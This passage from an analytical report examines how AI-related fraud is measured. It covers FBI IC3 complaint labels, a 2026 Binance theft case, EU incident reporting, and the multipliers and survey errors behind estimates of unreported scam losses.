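Each complaint has a single crime type, such as extortion or investment fraud. It can also have "descriptors", which the FBI uses to track the tools involved in a crime. The "AI Related" descriptor means that the information reported "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". IC3's analysts review complaints "as appropriate" and assign details such as the crime type and an adjusted loss.

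PPC Land, a marketing news site, takes this to mean that analysts applied the label only when the complainant had named AI. That is the natural reading, but it is unclear from the definition whether an analyst can add the label to a complaint whose writer never suspected AI, or remove it when the mention of AI is irrelevant.

News coverage often turned these mentions into stronger claims. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* described $632 million of investment losses as "confirmed" AI-assisted fraud, and HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* wrote of AI complaints "costing Americans nearly $893 million". The FBI's own wording encourages this. Its tables are headed "AI References", but the surrounding text refers to scams "involving AI" and to a "likely AI-nexus".

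### What makes up the total

The share of complaints that mention AI varies a great deal between types of crime.

| Crime type | All complaints | Mention AI | Share of complaints | Share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% | 7.3% |
| Harassment or stalking | 21,557 | 763 | 3.5% | 5.2% |
| Employment fraud | 24,688 | 691 | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 23,159 | 626 | 2.7% | 2.0% |
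| Extortion | 89,129 | 1,764 | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Technical support fraud | 47,794 | 574 | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | 803 | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| All complaints | 1,008,597 | 22,364 | 2.2% | 4.3% |

Investment fraud accounts for $632 million, or 71%, of the $893 million in claimed losses involving AI, but only a fifth of the complaints that mention AI. "Distress" scams, which use the cloned voice of a relative in trouble, are probably the best-known kind of AI fraud, yet victims claimed only a little over $5 million in losses from them, about 0.6% of the AI total.

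Complaints that mention AI have an average loss of about $40,000, almost twice the average of $20,699 for all complaints. Most of the difference arises because investment fraud, where losses are large whether or not anyone mentions AI, makes up a larger share of the complaints that mention AI. The average loss in investment fraud is about $145,000 for complaints that mention AI and $118,500 for all complaints. Outside investment fraud, the averages are about $14,500 and $13,100. These remaining gaps are modest, and AI need not be the reason for them. People who lose more money may write longer complaints, with more chances to mention AI.

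A few large claims can also distort the figures for smaller categories. Only 63 copyright and counterfeiting complaints mention AI, but they account for 38% of that category's losses.

Each complaint is supposed to have one crime type, but only 13,496 of the 22,364 AI complaints are listed under one. The other 8,868, or 40%, appear in no category. In the FBI's table for all complaints, only 24% are uncategorized. Uncategorized complaints mention AI about twice as often as categorized ones (3.7% compared with 1.8%). They involve only about $95 million in losses, so the loss figures are less affected. But anyone who quotes 22,364 as the number of AI frauds is including thousands of complaints whose subject is unknown.

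### Mention, use and necessity

Calling a fraud "AI-related" can mean one of three things, from the weakest claim to the strongest: the victim mentioned AI, the criminal or someone else in the chain of events used it, or the loss would not have happened without it. IC3 records whether victims mentioned AI, but readers usually want to know whether AI was used or whether it was necessary for the loss.

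A complaint can mention AI even when AI did not help the criminal. One victim might invest in a fund that promises to trade with AI, when neither the fund nor the software exists. Another might ask a chatbot whether a website is genuine and say so in her complaint. A third might wrongly guess that a fluent stranger was an AI.

Evidence that a criminal used AI also doesn't prove that the harm depended on it. Suppose a gang sends 10,000 fraudulent messages and 100 people pay. It then has a chatbot rewrite the messages and sends another 10,000, and 130 people pay. The gang used AI on all 130 victims, but only about 30 of them would have kept their money without it. Even a perfect investigation of each complaint could not identify those 30, because the figure comes from comparing the two groups.

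The result would be the same if the chatbot made the messages no more persuasive but let the gang send 13,000 of them. Sending more messages may matter more in practice than making them more persuasive. The FBI describes investment scammers using AI to generate thousands of conversations quickly, each of which looks different to its target. A victim sees only one of these conversations and can't tell how many others the scammer is having.

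One could try to estimate how much of the loss depended on AI by comparing years. Reported investment losses rose from $6.57 billion in 2024 to $8.65 billion in 2025. If people would have kept all of the $632 million linked to AI had AI not been used, and there were no such losses in 2024, AI would explain about 30% of the increase. But nobody can check the second assumption without an AI figure for 2024, and unrecognised uses of AI could account for more of the increase.

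Complaint totals also change for reasons that have little to do with AI. Complaints about phishing (messages that imitate a trusted sender) fell from 298,878 in 2023 to 191,561 in 2025, while convincing text became very easy to produce. Over the same period, phishing complaints from people aged 60 and over rose from 2,856 to 48,064. A change in scammers' behaviour could not plausibly multiply one age group's complaints by 17 while the total fell by a third. A change in how people report phishing, or in how IC3 classifies it, is more likely.

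### Missed AI and imagined AI

The FBI says many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved in investment fraud, and cites the gap between AI-linked investment losses and all investment losses as evidence. The gap alone can't show this, because it would be the same if scammers used AI in only 7% of cases. The pattern across crime types is better evidence for this claim.

In business email compromise, a fraudster poses as an executive or supplier to redirect a payment. The FBI says chat generators can quickly write official-sounding emails for this fraud, but only 0.5% of complaints about it mention AI, as do 0.4% of phishing complaints. Victims of these crimes have the least chance of noticing AI, because a well-written email looks the same whether a person or an AI wrote it. In investment fraud, where victims may see a fabricated video of a celebrity or hear a sales pitch about AI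 trading, 6% of complaints mention AI.

People aged 60 and over mentioned AI in 1.6% of their complaints, compared with 2.7% for those aged 17 or younger. Older victims may be worse at recognising AI, but the two groups also suffer different crimes. Extortion makes up more than a third of the complaints from minors.

Many victims don't recognise the fraud, let alone the tools behind it. Through Operation Level Up, the FBI contacts people who appear to be losing money to cryptocurrency investment scams. It notified 3,780 victims in 2025, and 78% of them had not known that they were being scammed. Victims who don't know this have no reason to complain to IC3 or to wonder whether a chatbot is writing the messages.

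Victims therefore miss AI that is there and report AI that isn't. The two errors combine in a simple way:

complaints in which AI was used = complaints that mention AI × (share of mentions that are right ÷ share of AI cases in which the victim mentions it)

If half the complaints that mention AI are right about it, and victims mention AI in one in five of the cases where criminals used it, the true number is 22,364 × 0.5 ÷ 0.2, or about 56,000 complaints. If nine in ten are right but victims mention AI in only one in twenty such cases, the number is about 403,000, or 40% of all complaints IC3 received. If three in ten are right and victims mention AI in six in ten such cases, it is about 11,000, half the published figure.

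PPC Land writes that the true scale is "almost certainly undercounted". By this formula, that is true if the share of AI mentions that are correct is higher than the share of AI cases that victims notice. It very probably is higher for emails and text messages, because victims have little chance of noticing AI in them. This is less certain for investment fraud, which has the most mentions and where AI is an obvious thing for a scammer to advertise. The FBI has published neither share. Analysts could estimate the first by investigating a random sample of complaints that mention AI. The second would be much harder to estimate, because they would also have to find AI in complaints that never mention it.

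Even if the published figures undercount the use of AI, they may not undercount the harm AI caused. In the example of the gang, AI was necessary for 30 of the 130 payments, or 23%. If that proportion held for all the money lost to frauds that used AI, the published $893 million would understate the losses AI caused only if those frauds had cost more than about $3.9 billion in total.

### The Binance theft

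These problems matter most when a single case is very large. Around 29 October 2026, hackers stole roughly $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's biggest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group it calls TraderTraitor, and North Korea denied responsibility.

People began attributing the theft to AI before Binance had explained how it happened. On 30 October, Sinkewicz (2026), in *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft*, quoted a commentator who saw the theft as the start of a wave of AI attacks. Lee Kwang-wook (2026), a South Korean lawyer, wrote in a column on 2 November that nobody had confirmed the use of AI, but that it was likely because the exchange was so well defended. This inference is weak, because skilled hackers robbed well-defended exchanges before they had capable AI. The next day, Binance's founder, Changpeng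 Zhao, said that AI was making hacking much easier. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) reported this general comment as the founder "blaming AI" for the breach.

Binance published its own account on 3 November. The attack began in June, when an engineer trying to install a popular AI coding tool clicked on a malicious advertisement. Landymore (2026) explains in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* that the engineer got a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program developers use to install other software. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the relevant credentials, but the hackers had already learned who worked on the team that builds its digital wallets.

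In September someone posing as a project director approached another engineer through a genuine job site. The engineer had an interview with a supposed HR representative, then one by text with a supposed chief executive, and received an assignment that contained malicious code. To win the engineer's trust, the hackers had shared a social media account with personal photos and videos. Landymore suggests they might have made these with AI, but Binance's report doesn't establish that they did.

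An AI system played a documented part on 20 October, when the hackers used one of Binance's internal AI tools to help them reach two more engineers' computers. They later drained the money through an engineer's machine. Ori Segal, who runs a security company, told The Jerusalem Post (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*) that the use of the AI tool was the only new element. The rest of the attack relied on a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission, and "none of it required a model".

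The laundering also looked automated, with the hackers moving the money through about 12,000 wallets in some 40,000 transactions. But a co-founder of the cryptocurrency-tracing company Elliptic thought this was probably ordinary automation under human supervision, not the work of an AI agent (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*).

AI appears in this case as bait, as a route between computers, and possibly as a way of faking photos. A complaint describing these events would mention AI and would qualify for IC3's label. The hackers also used AI, but the tool investigators identified belonged to the victim, which is not what most people mean by an AI cyberattack. Investigators may never know whether the hackers used AI of their own, because the hackers destroyed tools and traces as they went.

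It is harder to judge whether the internal AI tool was necessary. Without it, the hackers might have needed another way to reach those two computers. They might well have found one, since they had been working on the attack for months and had already got past Binance's defences by conventional means. But Binance says it stopped 57 other North Korean attempts in 2026, so success was far from guaranteed and the tool could have mattered. Editors at the AI Incident Database, who apply a similar test, could reasonably disagree about this case.

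Labeling the theft as AI-enabled would add only one to a count of incidents, but it would greatly increase any total measured in dollars. The stolen $6.3 billion is about seven times all the losses in IC3's AI complaints for 2025. In a year otherwise identical to 2025, the theft would bring total losses to about $27.2 billion, and AI's share would be 26% with the label and 3% without it. Even without the roughly $3 billion that had been frozen by early November, the stolen amount is almost four times the 2025 AI total.

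Dividing the loss among its causes doesn't solve the problem. Greig (2026) reports in *Binance CEO says 'months-long campaign' led to $6.3 billion theft* that Binance named five techniques: fake job interviews, malicious downloads, the compromised AI tool, the takeover of employees' computers and an advanced way of authorising transactions. If the theft needed all five, each was necessary for the whole loss, so a table of losses by technique would count the $6.3 billion five times and total $31.5 billion. IC3's descriptors also overlap, though to a lesser extent. About 74% of the losses in its AI complaints also count towards its cryptocurrency total, so adding the two would count that money twice.

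The Binance loss may not appear in IC3's figures for 2026. The FBI says IC3's numbers for ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, leave out cases that companies report directly to FBI field offices. If the FBI treats other attacks the same way, the total could depend on which part of the FBI the company contacted.

### Reports from companies in the European Union

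IC3 accepts complaints from abroad but receives too few to describe crime in other countries. In 2025, only 4,106 came from the United Kingdom and 3,056 from Germany.

The European Union's AI Act instead relies on reports from the companies that supply or use AI systems. As Mengesha and colleagues explain, providers and users of "high-risk" systems have to report serious incidents to national authorities, while providers of the most powerful general-purpose models report theirs to the EU's AI Office. Nobody has to combine the two sets of reports, and the definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious.

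A company that reports an incident with its own product knows that an AI system was involved, so these reports should contain far fewer cases where AI was wrongly blamed than IC3's complaints do. But they would miss most fraud. A company that sells voice-cloning software may never learn that a customer used it to defraud someone, and the customer won't report it. European reports could show more about failures of AI systems, but little about their use by criminals. Outside the EU, the only reporting laws that Mengesha and colleagues found as of May 2026 were California's and, from 2027, New York's. Both are too narrow to record ordinary fraud.

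### When most fraud involves AI

As more criminals use AI, labelling a crime "AI-enabled" will be less informative. Some of IC3's categories already have this problem. IC3 classes 85% of reported losses as "cyber-enabled fraud", meaning that criminals used the internet or other technology, which is almost no help in understanding how a fraud worked or how anyone could have prevented it. Cryptocurrency, another broad category, features in 18% of complaints and 54% of losses.

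AI could become routine in scams without the number of mentions showing it. Few victims bother to note that a scammer used email, and they may come to treat AI the same way. Some victims also recognise AI only by its mistakes. The FBI's warning signs for fake video interviews include lips that don't match the speech and coughs that don't match the picture. As the software improves, those signs will disappear, and mentions could fall while use keeps rising. But publicity about AI scams would push mentions up, so a rise or fall in the FBI's second year of figures will be difficult to interpret.

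It will also become harder to estimate how much AI adds to fraud, because doing so requires comparing frauds that use AI with similar ones that don't. Once nearly all scammers use a chatbot to write their messages, there will be hardly any frauds without AI left to compare. Researchers would have to rely on older data, from a time when banks' defences and people's habits were different.

Narrower labels, such as "a cloned voice impersonated a relative" or "the attacker took over the company's own AI tool", should stay useful for longer. They describe different crimes that call for different defences, and will still do so when AI is everywhere.

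## Surveys of fraud victims and estimates of unreported loss

Complaint totals leave out victims who never file a complaint. Surveys can reach some of them, but a few hundred victims then have to represent millions, and hardly anyone checks their answers.

### The Gallup survey

Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) reports a survey of 5,173 American adults, conducted by web and post in January and February 2026. Respondents came from a panel that Gallup recruits mainly by phoning random numbers. About 6%, or roughly 15 million people, said a scammer had tricked them out of money in 2025. Another 4% said this had happened to someone else in their household.

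*Scam Victims Report Billions Lost and Harm to Mental Health* (Ash, 2026), Gallup's own summary, reports that 56% of the losses were $500 or less. The median was $500, but the mean was $5,578 because the largest losses were tens of thousands of dollars.

That mean includes losses by other members of the household. For its national total, Gallup used only respondents who were victims themselves, whose mean loss was $4,371:

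5.8% of adults × 267.2 million adults × $4,371 ≈ $68 billion

The 95% interval around this estimate runs from $33 billion to $114 billion. The estimate also omits some losses, because each respondent described only the household's most costly scam of the year and the total excludes scams against children and teenagers.

About 79% of the victims told at least one organisation, most often a bank (55%) or a payment app (25%). Only 10% told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and 7% told federal law enforcement. In all, 13% told at least one of the two.

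The Stop Scams Alliance, which commissioned the work with Gallup, recruited companies and foundations to pay for it. They include JPMorganChase, Meta, AT&T, Match Group, Navy Federal Credit Union, the foundations of the American Bankers Association and of the brokerage regulator FINRA, and two sellers of fraud protection, Feedzai and Netcraft. A company that sells fraud protection benefits from a large total, while a bank or a social network may prefer a small one. Gallup published its main questions and its arithmetic, so readers can at least see how it calculated the total.

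### How many scams involved AI

Gallup also gave respondents a list of common scam features and asked which ones the scam had included. Respondents said that 12% of the scams had included "AI or a deepfake." Gallup warns that respondents may find AI hard to detect, and some were judging a scam that had happened to someone else in their household. Gallup asked 472 people this question, so the 12% represents fewer than 60 of them if weighting made little difference. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 9% to 15%.

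The FBI labeled 2.2% of its 2025 complaints as involving AI. One reason for the gap between this share and Gallup's is that Gallup asked every victim about AI, whereas the FBI's label applies only if the complaint mentions it. Asking helps people remember details such as a strange voice on the phone, but it can also lead them to guess. The FBI's total also includes data breaches, threats and other complaints that Gallup wouldn't count as scams. Neither share measures how often scammers used AI.

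Gallup's and the FBI's figures differ much more in the number of people affected than in AI's share of cases. If 12% of Gallup's 15 million victims encountered AI, that is about 1.8 million people, some 80 times the FBI's 22,364 AI-related complaints. The gap is this large because Gallup found about 15 victims for every complaint of any kind the FBI received, and its share for AI is more than five times as high. The larger factor, the ratio of all victims to all complaints, is not specific to AI.

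### Other estimates of the total

The FTC reported $15.9 billion in consumer fraud losses in a year (Crowdfund Insider, *US FTC Reports $15.9 Billion in Consumer Fraud Losses in Past Year*, 2026), and Gallup compares its own figure with this total. The total comes from about 3 million reports that consumers made to the FTC or its partner organisations. Investment scams account for $7.9 billion of it, according to the FTC's testimony to Congress in March 2026.

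*A Pervasive Threat* (Bera, 2025), an analysis of a survey of 3,812 adults for the Aspen Institute, a research and policy organisation, reports that 33% of adults had experienced a fraud or scam in the previous year and that victims lost $42.7 billion that was not refunded. The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026), published in March and updated in July, multiplies the FBI's complaint losses by 7.1 to estimate that all online scams and crimes cost $148.2 billion. The same multiplier raises the $893 million in AI complaints to $6.3 billion.

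In a report on older consumers, the FTC (2025) adjusted for unreported fraud and estimated 2024 losses at either $31.3 billion or $195.9 billion, depending on the share of large-fraud victims it assumed had filed a complaint.

| Source | Period | What the figure covers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC complaints | Fiscal year 2025 | Losses that consumers reported | $15.9 billion |
| FBI complaints | 2025 | Reported online crime, including losses by businesses | $20.9 billion |
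| Bera | Year to the end of 2024, roughly | Unrefunded losses from scams and unauthorised payments | $42.7 billion |
| Gallup | 2025 | Money lost through deception, before any refund | $68 billion |
| Consumer Federation of America | 2025 | FBI losses × 7.1 | $148.2 billion |
| FTC, adjusted | 2024 | Complaint losses, scaled up for silence | $31.3–195.9 billion |

Different definitions explain much of the spread. The survey behind Bera's figures counted any situation in which someone "takes or tries to take" a person's money, which includes failed attempts and a thief's use of a stolen card. Gallup excluded people who had lost nothing, and it excluded card fraud and identity theft unless the criminal had deceived the victim personally. The 33% and 6% figures are therefore not comparable estimates of how many Americans lose money to scams.

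The two surveys' results are closer than they look. Bera gives an average loss of nearly $2,400. If that average covers only people who had a net loss after refunds, Bera's $42.7 billion total implies about 18 million such people, or 7% of adults. Gallup's dollar total does not subtract refunds, but this probably explains only part of the difference between the two totals, since two-thirds of Gallup's victims recovered nothing.

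The same survey can give different fraud rates depending on how it defines a victim. *Financial Fraud in the United States, 2017* (Morgan, 2021) uses a US Bureau of Justice Statistics survey to count victims in five ways. The broadest definition includes anyone who said yes to an opening question about a type of fraud, which gives 3.9 million people. The narrowest requires that some victims also tried to get their money back and saw no chance of success, which gives 1.9 million. Morgan's main figure was 3.0 million, or 1.25% of adults.

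This rate was about a tenth of what the Bureau had expected. *Assessing the Quality of the National Crime Victimization Survey Supplemental Fraud Survey* (Langton, Krebs and colleagues, 2023) compared it with rates from 14 other sources, which ranged from under 0.1% to 21%. The researchers couldn't tell whether the other surveys had overcounted fraud or the Bureau had undercounted it. The other surveys might have used loose definitions or picked up false reports. The Bureau's questions might have been too narrow, or people might have held back because the questions came at the end of a survey about crime.

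### Where the multipliers come from

An underreporting multiplier is one divided by the share of harm that victims report. The Consumer Federation of America based its multiplier of 7.1 on Morgan, who found that 14% of fraud victims had told the police. The Federation describes this choice as cautious because several other studies found lower reporting rates.

However, the rate doesn't fit the FBI's data very well, because a victim who goes to the local police has not necessarily filed a complaint with the FBI's online centre. In the same survey, only 10.2% had told any federal consumer agency, a group in which Morgan includes both the FTC and the FBI centre. That figure alone would raise the multiplier to almost 10 or higher.

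Morgan surveyed individuals, but the FBI's losses include $3 billion from business email compromise, and companies may report fraud at quite different rates. Reporting rates also varied by type of fraud, from 10% for bad products and services to 37% for "relationship and trust" fraud, which includes romance scams. The Federation multiplies reported romance losses of $929 million by 7.1 to get $6.6 billion. Using the 37% rate would lower that estimate to $2.5 billion.

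Some estimates use a much lower complaint rate of 4.8%, for mass-market fraud, which gives a multiplier of about 21. Anderson (2021), in *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?*, calculated this rate from surveys in 2005, 2011 and 2017. In the 2017 survey, the median loss was $100, and three-quarters of victims who gave an amount had lost $250 or less, according to the FTC. Someone who loses $80 on a useless diet pill has little reason to write to the government, so the 4.8% rate is a very poor guide to how often people report losing a pension.

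The Crime Survey for England and Wales, a large official household survey, found that in the year to March 2019 victims reported about 15% of fraud incidents to the police or to Action Fraud, then the national reporting centre. The Consumer Federation of America cites this figure, which includes frauds that didn't involve the internet. It is close to the 14% in the American survey of 2017 and to Gallup's 13%, though the three surveys count reports to different bodies.

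The older reporting rates all date from before scammers had chatbots, and reporting habits can also change for simpler reasons. The FTC cites two economists who found that a redesign of its complaints website substantially increased the number of reports. If a larger share of victims complain, applying an old multiplier to new complaints will make fraud appear to have grown more than it did.

The estimated total loss depends heavily on the reporting rate used. The Federation's own comparison table lists rates from 2.6% to 43%. Applied to the FBI's $20.9 billion, the lowest rate would give a total of about $800 billion and the highest about $49 billion.

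The 7.1 multiplier implies much larger losses than the survey it came from. In 2017 the FBI centre recorded losses of $1.4 billion, according to an FBI release reposted by American Security Today. Multiplying that by 7.1 gives $9.9 billion, about three times the $3.2 billion that Morgan estimated fraud victims lost in total that year. The two figures needn't agree, because the FBI's covers businesses and more kinds of crime, and Morgan's survey may have missed many victims. But a gap this large is a reason to doubt that the multiplier is as cautious as it is supposed to be.

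### People who report have lost more

A larger problem is that 14% is a share of victims, and the Federation applies it to money. Doing so is correct only if people who report lose the same amount, on average, as people who don't.

Gallup's figures suggest that victims who report fraud lose roughly twice as much, on average, as those who don't. About 13% of victims reported to the FTC or federal law enforcement, but the $15.9 billion in FTC complaints is about 23% of Gallup's $68 billion total. At those rates, if 100 victims lost $100,000 between them, the 13 who reported lost about $1,800 each and the other 87 lost about $880 each. Multiplying reported losses by the ratio of all victims to reporting victims (100 ÷ 13, or 7.7) would therefore overstate the total, since the multiplier that gives Gallup's total is 68 ÷ 15.9, or 4.3.

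This is a rough test, because the two sources cover different populations. The FTC's total includes reports that came through state agencies, Better Business Bureaus (private groups that handle consumer complaints) and other partners, while Gallup's 13% leaves those out. The FTC's total also covers a fiscal year and counts every scam a person reports, while Gallup counted one per household. The $68 billion is also uncertain. At the bottom of Gallup's interval, victims who reported would have lost about six times as much as other victims, and at the top only slightly more.

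Gallup's survey also has more direct evidence: victims reported 3% of scams under $125 to federal authorities, 11% of those between $125 and $1,999, and 20% of those of $2,000 or more. About a quarter of victims were in the top group, and they must have lost more than 80% of the money, since everyone else lost less than $2,000. Weighting the three rates by money lost gives an overall reporting rate of 18% to 20%, and a multiplier of 5 to 5.5. If the reporting rate keeps rising for losses above $2,000, the multiplier is lower.

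Average losses in the complaints are consistent with this. The FTC received 2.6 million fraud reports in 2024, and Bera notes that 38% of them mentioned a loss. The average for those reports works out at about $13,000, three times the mean among victims in Gallup's survey a year later. The FBI's average for complaints with a loss was $64,782, though that figure includes businesses.

The Consumer Federation of America acknowledges that larger losses may be likelier to reach the authorities. It kept the 14% because no established national estimate exists for money, and still describes its total as a floor. That description is hard to defend, because a multiplier of 4.3 would scale the FBI's losses up to about $90 billion instead of $148 billion. Australia does provide good evidence for the Federation's position. The consumer regulator there compared its complaints with data from banks and surveys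 and found that actual losses were about eight times higher. A similar comparison in Canada implied a factor of five. Those multipliers apply to other countries' reporting services, but they show that the multiplier can be high for money as well as for victims.

The FTC's estimate allowed for the size of the loss, and its range shows how much the total depends on the cases with the largest losses. The FTC relied on *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* (Raval 2020), which took lists of known victims from nine enforcement cases and looked for the same companies in the complaint records. This avoids asking people whether they reported. The average reporting rate was 2.0% in cases with average losses below $1,000 and 6.7% in cases with average losses above that. None of the nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more.

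Yet people who lost at least $10,000 held 93% of the money in the FTC's complaints for 2024. If r is the share of such losses that victims report, the FTC's method comes to:

total loss = $19.5 billion + ($11.8 billion ÷ r)

The estimate of total losses has two parts: $19.5 billion for smaller losses, and the $11.8 billion reported for large losses divided by r, the share of large losses that gets reported. The total is about $196 billion if r is 6.7% and $31.3 billion if r is 100%. A rate of 25% would give $67 billion, close to Gallup's figure for the following year. Nobody has measured r, but Bera quotes the $196 billion as the FTC's estimate and leaves out the lower figure.

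### The $6.3 billion for AI

The Federation's AI figure has these problems and others. Investment fraud made up 71% of the reported losses linked to AI, but Morgan's survey found too few victims of investment fraud to give a reporting rate for them. The 7.1 therefore comes almost entirely from other kinds of fraud. The Federation also assumes that AI accounts for the same share of unreported losses as of reported ones.

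Gallup's survey allows a crude cross-check. If scams involving AI cost as much on average as other scams, they account for 12% of the $68 billion lost, or about $8 billion. Given the sampling error in both numbers, the total could be anywhere from about $3 billion to $17 billion, so $6.3 billion is plausible, but so is half that amount. Both calculations depend on victims noticing that AI was used, and neither shows how much of the money they would have kept without it.

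### A few large answers

Surveys of losses are much less reliable than surveys of opinion. Florêncio and Herley (2011) explain why in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, starting with studies of sexual behaviour. Men report several times as many female partners as women report male partners, which is impossible in a closed population with equal numbers of men and women. Most of the difference comes from a very small group of men who claim enormous numbers of partners.

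Money lost to fraud has the same lopsided distribution. In Gallup's survey, each respondent represents about 51,700 adults, ignoring weights. A respondent who lost $500 adds $26 million to the estimated national total, and one who lost $100,000 adds $5.2 billion. If a respondent who lost $5,000 types an extra zero, the total rises by $2.3 billion, while dropping a zero lowers it by only $0.23 billion. Losses can't go below zero but have no upper limit, so mistakes and exaggerations tend to push the total up.

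In a 2006 FTC survey of identity theft, which reached 4,917 people, the researchers excluded two answers as not credible or not identity theft. Including them would have added $37.3 billion to the estimated loss, more than tripling the published figure.

A sample can also miss the biggest losses. About 130,000 people told the FTC in 2024 that they had lost $10,000 or more. A survey the size of Gallup's would include, on average, two or three of them. Other people certainly lost that much and never complained, but most of the estimated loss would still come from very few respondents, so a new sample could give a quite different total.

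Florêncio and Herley suggest using the ratio of the mean to the median as a simple warning sign. The ratio for American household wealth is about 4, and they think anything higher requires impractically large samples. Gallup's ratio is 11. They would also discard any survey that doesn't publish its median, but Gallup publishes its median and mean, with an interval for each. Gallup is open about the imprecision of its $68 billion total, but most people who quote the figure leave out the interval.

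Researchers can limit the influence of extreme answers by capping them. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance did this in a 2025 survey of 2,500 Americans and estimated losses at $64.8 billion, according to the Consumer Federation of America. A cap limits the effect of false answers, but it also removes some of the real losses at the top of the distribution, where most of the money is. Wealth surveys handle this problem better by drawing a second sample from households that are probably very rich. To do the same for fraud, researchers would need a list of people likely to have lost very large sums, and only banks could supply one.

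### Rare harms and false alarms

Counting victims is easier than adding up their losses, as long as the harm is fairly common. When a harm is rare, even a few respondents who wrongly report being victims can outnumber the real victims in a survey.

A hypothetical survey asks 5,000 people about two harms. The first has happened to 5% of them (250 people) and the second to 0.2% (10 people). Every victim reports the harm, but so do 1% of non-victims, because they misread the question, confuse a bad purchase with a fraud or make something up. About 298 people report the common harm, and 84% of them are real victims. About 60 report the rare harm, and about 50 of those reports are false. A larger sample doesn't help, because the number of false reports grows in proportion to the number of real ones.

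The false answers also make growth look smaller than it is. If the number of real victims of the rare harm doubles from 10 to 20, the survey count rises from about 60 to 70, an increase of only 17%. Comparing two years cancels out a steady capture rate, because it multiplies the true number by the same amount each year, but it doesn't cancel out false answers, which are added to that number. New kinds of AI-enabled harm are usually rare at first, so a general survey is a poor way to detect them early.

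Uneven willingness to answer causes a different error. Florêncio and Herley show that for a rare harm:

estimated rate ≈ true rate × (response rate of victims ÷ response rate of everyone else)

If victims are twice as likely as others to fill in a questionnaire about scams, the estimate will be about twice the true rate. Researchers suspect this happened in a 2007 phishing survey by the research firm Gartner, which estimated a victim rate ten times as high as other methods did. Weighting by age, sex and education, as Gallup did, doesn't correct for this difference in response rates. But the bias should be smaller in a standing panel that covers many topics than in a one-off survey that advertises its subject.

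Surveys also miss real victims. The Consumer Federation of America cites a review by the Stanford Center on Longevity, which found that many participants don't admit to being victims, with error rates as high as 78%. Shame may be one reason, and some people never realise they were deceived. So survey counts of victims aren't necessarily too high, even though errors in the amounts tend to overstate them.

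### Memory and change over time

People forget small losses, which lowers survey counts of victims. They also often remember a striking event as more recent than it was, which survey researchers call telescoping, and this can raise the counts. Gallup asked in early 2026 about scams between 1 January and 31 December 2025. At 15 million victims a year, about 2.5 million people would have lost money in the last two months of 2024. If half of them placed the scam in 2025, the count for 2025 would be about 8% too high.

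People remember large losses better than small ones, so they are probably also more likely to report a large loss from another year as if it happened in the survey year. The survey would then count too few small scams and too many large ones, which would raise the average loss. Gallup reduced the problem by asking soon after the year ended and naming exact dates, but it had no records to check the answers against.

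If Gallup repeats the survey with the same questions, many of these errors should stay about the same, so a large change in the estimated number of victims would probably be real. Smaller changes will be hard to interpret, especially in the share of scams involving AI. With samples of this size, a rise in that share from 12% to 16%, an increase of a third, would be within sampling error.

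## Shame and other reasons victims stay silent

Only 13% of the scams in Gallup's survey were reported to the FTC or federal law enforcement, and journalists usually attribute this kind of underreporting to shame. According to Fortune's *What a fool I was* (2026), an investigation by the Associated Press and the documentary series FRONTLINE, "most scam victims are too embarrassed to report". In Marketplace's *73% of US adults have been victim of online scams* (2025), a presenter said that about three-quarters of people who lost money to online scams hadn't told law enforcement, and gave shame and fear as reasons.

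If victims stay silent mainly out of shame, official counts will mostly miss embarrassing harms. If they stay silent mainly because they expect nothing to come of a report, the counts will mostly miss small losses and crimes the police rarely solve.

### Why fraud victims don't report

Gallup asked victims who had not reported why they hadn't, and they could give several reasons. In 75% of these cases the victim didn't think reporting would help get the money back, in 64% they didn't think it would help stop future scams, and in 58% they weren't sure where to report. Since 79% of victims told at least one organisation, the question probably went to only about 100 people, so the 75% could be anywhere from about 65% to 85%. Gallup treats the belief that reporting is futile as the main explanation and doesn't discuss embarrassment alongside these three reasons.

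AP-NORC (2026), a February 2026 poll of 1,133 American adults, asked everyone whether they would know how to report a scam and whom they trusted to help. It also asked the 341 people who had given scammers money or personal information where they had reported it, but it did not ask victims why they stayed silent.

| | Very or extremely confident they would know how to report | Trust it a great deal or quite a bit to help | Victims who reported there |
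|---|---|---|---|
| Bank or card company | 55% | 47% | 58% |
| Social media company or other platform | 23% | 6% | 45% |
| Federal law enforcement | 25% (federal or state) | 24% | 15% |

Shame can't easily explain why victims were almost four times as likely to tell their bank as federal law enforcement. Describing a scam to a bank employee is probably at least as embarrassing as filling in a form on a government website. But a bank may be able to return the money, and people know how to contact it. Hardly anyone trusts platforms to help, yet 45% of victims still reported to them, most likely because pressing a report button takes a few seconds.

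The size of the loss also matters. Victims in Gallup's survey were several times more likely to report large losses to federal authorities than small ones. Yet the victims Gallup interviewed at length often described shame and self-blame "regardless of the amount lost" (*Americans Lost an Estimated $68 Billion to Scams in 2025*, 2026). If small losses are as shameful as large ones, shame can't explain why victims report large ones more often. The interviews covered only 20 people, but Morgan's 2017 survey gives a similar result. Victims told the police about romance scams and similar frauds far more often than about bad products and services.

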